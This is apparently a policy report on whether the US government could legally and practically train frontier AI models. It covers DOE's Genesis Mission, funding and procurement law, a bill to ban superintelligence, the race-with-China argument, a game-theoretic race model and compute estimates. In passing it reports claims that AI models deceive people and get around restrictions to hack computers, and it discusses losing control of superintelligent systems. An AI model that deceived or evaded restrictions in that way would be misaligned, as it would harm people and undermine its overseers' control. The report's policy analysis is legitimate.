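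Another stopgap is quite possible. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) reports that the White House sent Congress its funding requests for one on November 23. Such requests often fail. In August, *Senate releases stopgap with disaster, environment funds* (Picon, 2026) described a Senate stopgap that left out some of what the White House had wanted. As of November 23, the last vote on the mission's money in the regular energy bill was the House committee's approval in April.

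The dispute has slowed the mission's growth but not stopped it, because DOE pays for most of Genesis out of its regular accounts. A frontier training programme would be more vulnerable to such disputes because it would need more money than those accounts could cover. It would also need that money for several years, while Congress decides funding one year at a time and often late.

### Accepting $2.5 billion from companies

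The companies' $2.5 billion in commitments to Genesis is more than five times the Senate committee's ceiling. If DOE could accept any help it liked, that ceiling would mean little, so the legal basis for the contributions deserves attention. The total may cover several different arrangements:

- **Gifts.** The Department of Energy Organization Act lets the secretary accept gifts of property that help the department's work. A donated server is plainly property, but access to a company's model looks more like a service. A separate part of the Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to accept voluntary services in most cases. GAO permits free services if the provider agrees in writing beforehand that it will not ask for payment.
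- **Joint research agreements.** A national laboratory and a company can sign a cooperative research and development agreement under 15 U.S.C. 3710a. The company may contribute money, staff and equipment. The laboratory may contribute anything except money.
- **Cost sharing.** A company may spend its own money on its own part of a project, as Arcee does when it secures the computing power for Genesis-Science-1. The government receives no cash, so the rule against supplementing appropriations hardly applies.
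- **Discounts.** A company may sell access at a very low price, which makes the government an ordinary customer with a good deal.

DOE can therefore probably accept most of the help lawfully. Model access is the part most likely to be disputed. None of these arrangements expands DOE's mission, so even if donated chips made a frontier training run affordable, DOE would still need a statute that covers it. Congress should also ask to see the larger agreements to learn what the companies get in return.

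### The rule against competing with private firms

Contractors run 16 of DOE's 17 national laboratories as federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs). An FFRDC works for its sponsoring agency under a long-term agreement and has access to government data and facilities that an ordinary contractor would not get. Because this access could give it an unfair advantage over private firms, section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules, states that an FFRDC should not use its privileged information or facilities to compete with the private sector.

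The FAR adds two firmer restrictions. An FFRDC may not bid against private firms for ordinary federal contracts, and it may work for customers other than its sponsor only when the private sector cannot supply the work. A laboratory that trained a model for DOE's own scientists would violate neither. The risk would grow if it offered the model to agencies that could buy a similar one from a company, or released it free to the public. Genesis-Science-1 avoids much of the problem because Arcee trains and releases the model, although a competitor could still complain that Arcee benefits from the laboratories' help.

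The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for AI. Before sponsoring it, Commerce would have to show under FAR 35.017-2 that existing sources cannot meet its needs and that it has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. The federation argues that the Software Engineering Institute, an existing FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University, concentrates on defence, and that the government needs people with deep technical expertise who can act in the public interest.

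That argument is persuasive for testing, because a company is a poor judge of its own model. It would be much weaker for frontier training, where the sponsor would have to identify a need that company models could not meet, perhaps in classified work.

The federation's proposed laboratory would measure models, look for security problems and support standards and export controls, not develop frontier models. Staff would mostly experiment on models that others had trained, though they might train much smaller ones. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For a full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of roughly $130 million.

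Setting up an FFRDC can be slow: Commerce published the first notice for its cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and awarded the contract to run it 17 months later, in September 2014. Congress can strengthen the legal basis by explicitly authorising a centre, as it did for the Department of Homeland Security in 2002. It could also specify in the statute whether the laboratory may train frontier models, which would be worth doing because critics have complained that some FFRDCs drift beyond their original missions.

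### Bills that would direct or forbid the work

Congress has so far told the Pentagon to plan for very advanced AI, but not to build it. A 2025 Senate bill proposed a steering committee on artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to BillTrack50, senior defence officials would forecast the technology, examine what adversaries were doing and write a strategy for adopting it. Congress included a version of this committee, called the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The committee could recommend that the Pentagon train its own model, but the recommendation would not come with funding.

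Another pending bill would give DOE a large role in testing. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, DOE would have 90 days to set up a programme to evaluate systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 50 times the estimated training compute of the largest K2-Horizon model. Developers could not deploy such a system without taking part. DOE would learn much more about frontier models, but the bill would not direct it to train one.

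By contrast, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would restrict AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

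The bill would ban systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics. One is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. Roll Call mentions others, including the ability to deceive people or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that it would outlaw leading models already in use. The sponsors' statements support this reading, since they said that today's models can automate research and get around restrictions to hack into computers.

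A ban that bound DOE would therefore affect future training runs, and it could also cover the company models that Genesis researchers already use and perhaps the self-improving scientific models that Congress paid DOE to begin in 2025.

Whether the proposal would bind DOE depends largely on the word "person". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the proposal, refers to any "person or entity" and does not mention federal agencies. Unless a statute defines "person" differently, federal law applies the word to individuals, companies and other private organisations, and the Supreme Court presumes that it excludes the federal government. The Court applied this presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), holding that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could challenge a patent through certain procedures.

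Courts can set this presumption aside, however. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a law under which "no person" could intercept and disclose messages applied to federal agents. A lawyer could make a similar argument here, because a superintelligent system would be no safer if DOE owned it. But the sponsors propose prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for entities, and neither punishment suits a government department. If the final law does not mention agencies, the narrower reading, which excludes them, seems somewhat more likely.

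Even the narrower reading would block most public projects. The contractors that run the national laboratories and companies like Arcee are persons in the ordinary legal sense. They might claim to share the government's exemption, but that would be a serious risk because Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Civil servants, however, might remain free to do the same work in a government building. It is hard to see why anyone would want that result, and Congress could avoid it by naming federal agencies and their contractors in the definition.

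A ban that covered agencies without exception could hinder the new department, which would have to monitor dangerous systems and supervise their destruction. Its staff might need to hold a system temporarily to do this. A narrow exception for testing and disposal would allow that without letting an agency train such a system.

The Los Angeles Times described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before that Congress ends. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, which he thinks might attract Republicans. Its sponsors would face the same choice about agencies. To keep up with companies, a public laboratory would probably need AI to do much of its research, so even a narrow ban could make the project impossible.

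### How the European Union grants such powers

The European Union requires more explicit permission at the start. Its bodies can perform only the tasks that EU law gives them, so the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers meet, had to pass a regulation to create the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. This body buys and operates supercomputers with money from the EU, national governments and private partners. Its current founding regulation dates from 2021.

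The European Commission wanted EuroHPC to support "AI factories", which give companies and researchers computing power and technical help for training AI models. EuroHPC's existing regulation did not cover this task, so the Council amended it in June 2024. The new authority was still mainly to supply computing to others. An American agency can often start by reading an old research statute broadly and seeing whether Congress objects. The European procedure is slower, but it requires the member governments to agree on what the body may do before it starts.

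## Testing the argument from a race with China

An agency with the legal authority and money to train a frontier model would still need a good reason to do it. Officials in Washington often cite China, and describe AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. Critics call this the race framing. If the officials are right, and companies cannot win the contest alone, a public programme might be worth its cost and dangers.

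### The argument and its premises

Two documents made this argument well known in 2024. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. One essay, *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study relations between the two countries, called for such a project.

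Aschenbrenner's argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence will decide who holds military and economic power. He expects it to make the whole US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war.
2. A rival state is close. He expects China to launch a formidable effort of its own, or simply to steal the American one.
3. Companies cannot win or keep their secrets unaided. He thinks start-ups cannot protect their weights from a determined intelligence service, and that competition will push them to rush past safety problems.
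4. The government must therefore take charge, because only it can provide enough security, a legitimate chain of command and an alliance of democracies.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as a forecast that the government will step in, whether or not that turns out well. No such government project was publicly under way by early December 2026, although his forecast has two years left to run. He also gives reasons for wanting one. One is that he does not want a chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he trusts courts, elections and military tradition more than any company's board. That reason does not depend on China, so it could hold even if the rest of the argument failed.

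The Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. Congress would give the executive branch long-term contracting powers and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI goods a "DX rating", the top priority under the rules for defence supplies. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that the rating would put the government first in line for chips, electrical transformers and models, but would not let it seize private property.

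The Commission gave little justification for any of this. Ball found no other mention of AGI or the Manhattan Project in the nearly 800-page report, even though it had a detailed section on AI competition with China. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, did give Reuters a reason. He said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that quotes him. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company.

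Two commissioners were still promoting the idea in a February 2025 interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* does not list an AGI project among the ten priorities for 2025, although one of the ten is classified and concerns competition in AI and other technologies.

Neither proposal requires civil servants to train a model. The Commission wanted to pay companies. Aschenbrenner expects leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and to work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports joint development or a takeover more than a new public laboratory.

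### How officials use the race framing

US officials now routinely describe AI development as a race. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the order that launched the Genesis Mission also opened by describing a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

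The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has gone furthest. In its January 9 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth tells his staff that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks that an AI system won't fully pursue the goals its makers intend. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

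Hegseth's instructions are less radical than this language suggests. He wants the department to start using the newest company models within 30 days of their public release, and to offer leading American models to its three million personnel. Under the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning", he credits small competing teams with America's commercial lead. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets the strategy as a race to adopt AI, which will be won by the side that learns and fields it fastest.

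The department that talks most freely about a race has mainly decided to buy models from companies. The public part of its strategy is evidence against the last step of Aschenbrenner's argument, because Hegseth accepts that there is a race and still wants companies to keep building the models. The strategy also has classified annexes, which may contain something more ambitious.

### Would the first superintelligence decide military power?

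Nobody can test this premise directly, because superintelligence does not yet exist. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) sets out what would have to happen for it to be true. The gain in military power would have to be sudden, because other states could see a gradual gain coming and build their own systems. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still destroy American cities is not at America's mercy.

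Some analysts worry that a superintelligent system could find hidden submarines or build a perfect missile defence, which is possible but not established. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods.

Ball doubts that nuclear weapons are the right comparison for AI. A modern army cannot fight without electricity or computers, but nobody thinks of them as weapons, and a Manhattan Project for electricity would have been odd. He points out that many of the military uses the Commission discusses, such as autonomous drones and better target recognition, probably do not need a very large general-purpose model. If he is right, a country gains more from using AI widely than from building the best model a few months sooner.

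### How close China is, and what its government is doing

This premise has better evidence. Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!* summarises a 2026 report on open models in which the Commission concluded that Chinese laboratories have largely closed the performance gap with the best Western models. The strongest models are still American, but China is close enough that the argument deserves an answer.

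Chinese models are also popular with American companies. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a congressional report with figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60 percent of American token requests on the service went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot. These figures reflect price as well as quality, so they do not show that China is ahead in capabilities.

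China is further behind in computing power. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that the Commission's November 2026 annual report found the gap still significant, mainly because of US export controls. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still trail Nvidia. Chinese companies have got around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, and the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop them, also in November.

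The Chinese state wants AI for its armed forces. *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) reports that Chinese military bodies repeatedly tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips between 2019 and 2025, for uses including cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري*, from Syria's state news agency SANA and so a weak source, adds that Chinese exercises in 2026 used AI to recognise targets and support commanders' decisions, and that China displayed a system for controlling drone swarms.

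Habertürk reports that Beijing has made "embodied" AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles, a strategic priority in the civilian economy. Beijing also invests in AI companies through government guidance funds.

In China, as in the United States, companies train the frontier general-purpose models. The Chinese ones include Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. None of the activity described above involves a government laboratory training such a model. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. A secret project is possible, but it would have to compete for chips that are already scarce in China. The evidence therefore suggests a close commercial rivalry, and a military one in particular applications, but it does not show that China has a state project for the United States to match.

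### Whether companies can win and keep their secrets

American companies have kept the lead without a national project, so the claim that they cannot win the race rests mostly on the danger of theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how to secure a national effort, says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes Aschenbrenner's forecast that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

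That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether he was right. Successful spying could explain China's rapid progress, but so could the skill of Chinese researchers or their use of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one and does not require a break-in.

If the laboratories do leak badly, the obvious remedy is to protect them. The government could do much of this by vetting staff, guarding data centres and sharing intelligence about attacks, none of which requires an agency to decide how to train the next model. A public laboratory would also have to keep its own secrets, and Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. They add that strict isolation and surveillance might drive away the best researchers, and that a single secure site would be easier to attack.

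The government also had to pay for the Manhattan Project because there was no market for atomic bombs in 1942, whereas investors already spend on AI at the scale of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Those projects each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output at their peak, which would now be roughly $100 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compares this with the yearly investment that companies have committed to Stargate, a single private data-centre programme.

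The engineers of both projects also knew they would have succeeded once a bomb exploded or an astronaut returned safely from the moon. Researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and a developer that reached it would want to build a better system. Congress would find it hard to know when an AGI project had finished, or whether it was failing.

Aschenbrenner thinks the government will probably be late to start an AI project, as it was with the atomic bomb, and so should start early. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and that an American committee ignored British findings about the bomb for months in 1941. Starting early is reasonable if the project is inevitable. But the Manhattan Project is also a warning about races, because it began out of fear of a German bomb, and Germany turned out to have no serious programme to build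 one.

### A mathematical model of a race

A race could be dangerous even if every premise so far were true. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

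A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** Every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.
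- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/*k*, or 1 if that is smaller, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if *μ* is less than *k*, and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) otherwise.
- **Everyone knows every team's capability.** The most capable team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if that is smaller, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if *μ* is less than *e*. Otherwise it is that amount plus (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ).

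If two bitter rivals know nothing about capabilities, then *n* = 2, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and the first formula gives *s* = 0.5, an even chance of disaster. The teams settle there because the gain from cutting safety slightly is offset by the added risk. If one team lowered its safety from 0.50 to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain about 0.005. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, disaster would be one percentage point more likely, which reduces its expected payoff by about 0.005 and cancels the gain. If both teams had started at 0.6, the gain would have been larger than the loss, and each would have cut its precautions.

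The table below applies the formulas to this case and three variations.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and *μ* is high. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent.

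More enmity always raises the risk, at least until the teams are taking no precautions. A higher *μ* lowers the risk, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions.

Less intuitively, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

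The model gives a government reason not to simply add a public laboratory to the existing competitors. In the worked case, a third team would raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. Merging teams would usually lower the risk, although mergers have problems that the model leaves out. Describing AI development as a race probably increases *e*, because it leads each side to regard the other's success as a catastrophe.

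The percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts, because nobody can measure *e* or *μ* for real developers. Teams in the model also cannot stay out of the race or make an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a later paper, models firms that agree to slow down but whose internal progress stays hidden until they release a product. The longer it stays hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating, and the more tempting cheating becomes. Secrecy might therefore make an unavoidable race a little safer but also make a race harder to avoid.

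People seem to behave somewhat as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it gives some reason to worry about officials who keep hearing their country is about to lose.

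### The case that racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions of the race argument and try to show that it still fails. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know that, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. If China could steal the results instead, it would have less need to attack, but the United States would gain no lead.

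A system that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. If the United States kept control of it, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, which could end the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration of a trust dilemma, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by matching its rival's choice. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

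The real payoffs could be quite different, and a government that thought it could win safely would assign a much higher payoff to racing alone. The paper also gives an example of how a rational country might race. Suppose US officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they think a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, they will build it.

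The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether each side could check that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful, since frontier companies train their commercial models on the same kinds of chips and in the same data centres that such a project would use. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make checking even harder.

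In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reach a similar conclusion about a Manhattan Project by considering deterrence. They argue that a state which seems about to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage it. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A huge government project, they argue, would be easy to see and would invite such sabotage. They still want the United States to compete, and they favour measures such as making more advanced chips at home.

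Critics doubt that the threat would work. Cyberattacks might only delay a project, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and that a state might take that risk again if it could see its rival's AI improving itself very quickly. If deterrence fails, states have one less reason not to race, but they would still risk losing control of the AI they build.

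Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI at Cambridge, questions whether the race exists. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them believe it, and others may be exaggerating because technology companies benefit from fear of China. He is more worried that the story could come true, since China may start racing if it becomes convinced the United States already is.

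The companies may be right about the race despite their motives, but those motives are a good reason to ask for evidence from other sources. American policy has also been inconsistent with an all-out race. The government has relaxed its limits on chip sales to China several times, which would be strange if it thought a few months' lead would decide the balance of power.

### How supporters of the race reply

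Aschenbrenner accepts that racing is dangerous but argues that losing would be worse. His main answer on safety is that a comfortable lead gives a country time to fix problems. If tests showed that a new system might be unreliable, a country a year ahead could stop for three months to fix it, while closely matched companies could not. He argues that the United States could then use its position to stop other countries from building superintelligence, and offer them a share of the peaceful benefits in return, much as it once offered help with nuclear power.

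This reply would be a good one if the lead were large and the government cautious, but neither looks likely at present. The Commission found that Chinese laboratories have largely closed the gap, so little lead remains. Hegseth's strategy puts speed ahead of alignment, although it concerns the use of AI and not the training of superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that faster development leaves less time for safety work. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

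A supporter can also argue that restraint is not possible, because China would cheat or some other country would go ahead. Nobody can rule this out, and if true, it would justify preparing for a competition, but it would not show that a government agency should do the research.

### What a race would and would not justify

If the race is real and the United States must stay ahead, that would justify a good deal of government action. The Commission itself attributes China's shortage of computing power mainly to export controls, so enforcing them is probably among the most useful things the government can do. Protecting laboratories against spies would directly address Aschenbrenner's third premise. Testing Chinese models, which Congress has already asked NIST to do, would show how close the race is.

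The popularity of cheap Chinese models comes closer to justifying public research. Uren praises a recommendation in the congressional report that the United States build up its own open-weight models, because American firms will otherwise keep using Chinese ones. Private developers may not supply enough open-weight models, since they have to give the weights away. A government could reasonably fund such models or help make them, as DOE is doing with Genesis-Science-1, but the models need not be at the frontier.

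Frontier capabilities research is harder to justify because a public laboratory might take scarce chips, electricity and experienced researchers away from companies. A DX rating would make this worse by letting the government's project buy equipment ahead of the leading companies. Expanding the public programme could therefore reduce the United States' lead over China.

The government would have a better reason to build a frontier model itself if China were secretly training one in a state laboratory, or if American companies ran out of money or refused to do essential defence work. Proof that no company could protect its weights, even with full government help, would also strengthen the case. Officials may have classified evidence of some of these things, and a legislator should ask for it before voting for a programme based on the race argument.

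## Estimating whether a public laboratory could reach the frontier

A government with a good reason to build a frontier model might still be unable to. A US agency could probably assemble enough computing power to train a model of the size Anthropic typically released in 2026. Keeping up with the leading companies would be much harder, because their best methods are secret and they continue to improve while a newcomer is still building. Smaller countries face the same obstacles with less money, but some have a stronger reason to try because Washington can cut off their access to American models.

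### How much computing power a frontier model takes

Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) takes this from a December post by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes post-training, and many of the models needed considerably less. The figure may not cover Anthropic's largest models. One commenter on that page guesses that Fable 5 took about three times as much.

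Running 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for about 13 days would be enough to perform 10²⁶ operations. Each chip can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, which is common in training, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data. If they achieve 40 percent of that rate, a reasonable figure for a well-run project, together they do 100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 1.1 million seconds.

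DOE plans a machine of exactly this size. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, with 100,000 Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000, both at Argonne National Laboratory (Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*). The table shows the same calculation for DOE's new machines.

| Machine | Status in early December 2026 | AI chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
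|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | Open since mid-November | About 4,030 from AMD | 290 days |
| Equinox (Argonne) | Due in the first half of 2026, apparently late | 10,000 Blackwell | 129 days |
| Solstice (Argonne) | Announced, with no public completion date | 100,000 Blackwell | 13 days |
| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | Delivery due in 2028 | Number not public | Unknown |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the whole machine works on one model without a break and that post-training uses the chips as efficiently as pretraining, which it usually does not. Training partly at 8-bit precision, however, could shorten them.

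DOE cannot give all of Lux to one model because the Genesis Mission gets half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a server with eight chips), according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). AMD and paying customers get the rest. If the mission cancelled all its other work on Lux for a year, its share would supply about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of what the example needs. That would still be more than enough for a model like the largest K2-Horizon, which took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

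Equinox would be more useful, but it seems to be behind schedule. NVIDIA (2025) expected it in the first half of 2026, but in mid-November Oak Ridge was still calling Lux the first major addition to DOE's computing for Genesis (The Vanguard USA, *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, 2026).

Solstice is the most important machine for this question and also the least certain. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, could not establish who would pay for it or where it would be located. A system of that size costs several billion dollars, whereas DOE's entire deal with AMD for Lux and Discovery is worth $1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). DOE's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) also announces two machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Mission and Vision.

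Published speeds can make comparisons between these machines misleading. The Top500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, measures 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations need but AI training mostly does not. Advertised AI speeds may instead assume too little precision. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, or 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for each chip, about nine times the rate in the example. A chip can reach that speed only with very low-precision arithmetic, which developers seldom use for a whole training run.

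The companies' data centres are much larger. Epoch AI put the computing equipment at Colossus 2, Elon Musk's site in Memphis, at 946 megawatts in September 2026. Solstice would need nearly 200 megawatts, about a fifth as much, because each Blackwell chip uses a little under 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If that continued and Solstice opened at the end of 2027, it would have roughly a twentieth of the capacity of the largest site, and a leading developer normally uses several sites.

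A government could also rent chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and that the total was probably below half even with the laboratories inside Google and Meta. But the leading developers' share is growing, so renting enough to reach the frontier will probably get harder.

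### Why one training run does not make a frontier laboratory

If the final run takes 10 to 23 percent of research computing, as in Denain and Wu's estimates, the full research programme behind one 10²⁶ FLOP model would occupy Solstice for two to four months. DOE could manage that if it turned away other scientists, so computing power alone does not rule out a public attempt at a model of this size.

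The methods are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic can do so much with 10²⁶ operations because its researchers have learned to get more from each one. A laboratory without that knowledge would train a worse model with the same amount of compute, so the low figure is less encouraging for a newcomer than it looks.

Part of the knowledge concerns post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text, from the skills added later through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that the K2 Team used for its specialist models. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A public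 laboratory could therefore complete an excellent pretraining run and still be well behind the frontier.

Companies have little reason to publish these methods. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. After seeing internal data and interviewing staff, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its best guess was that AI itself was speeding up the research. Anthropic removed many details from the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said they were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's 2026 article of the same title.

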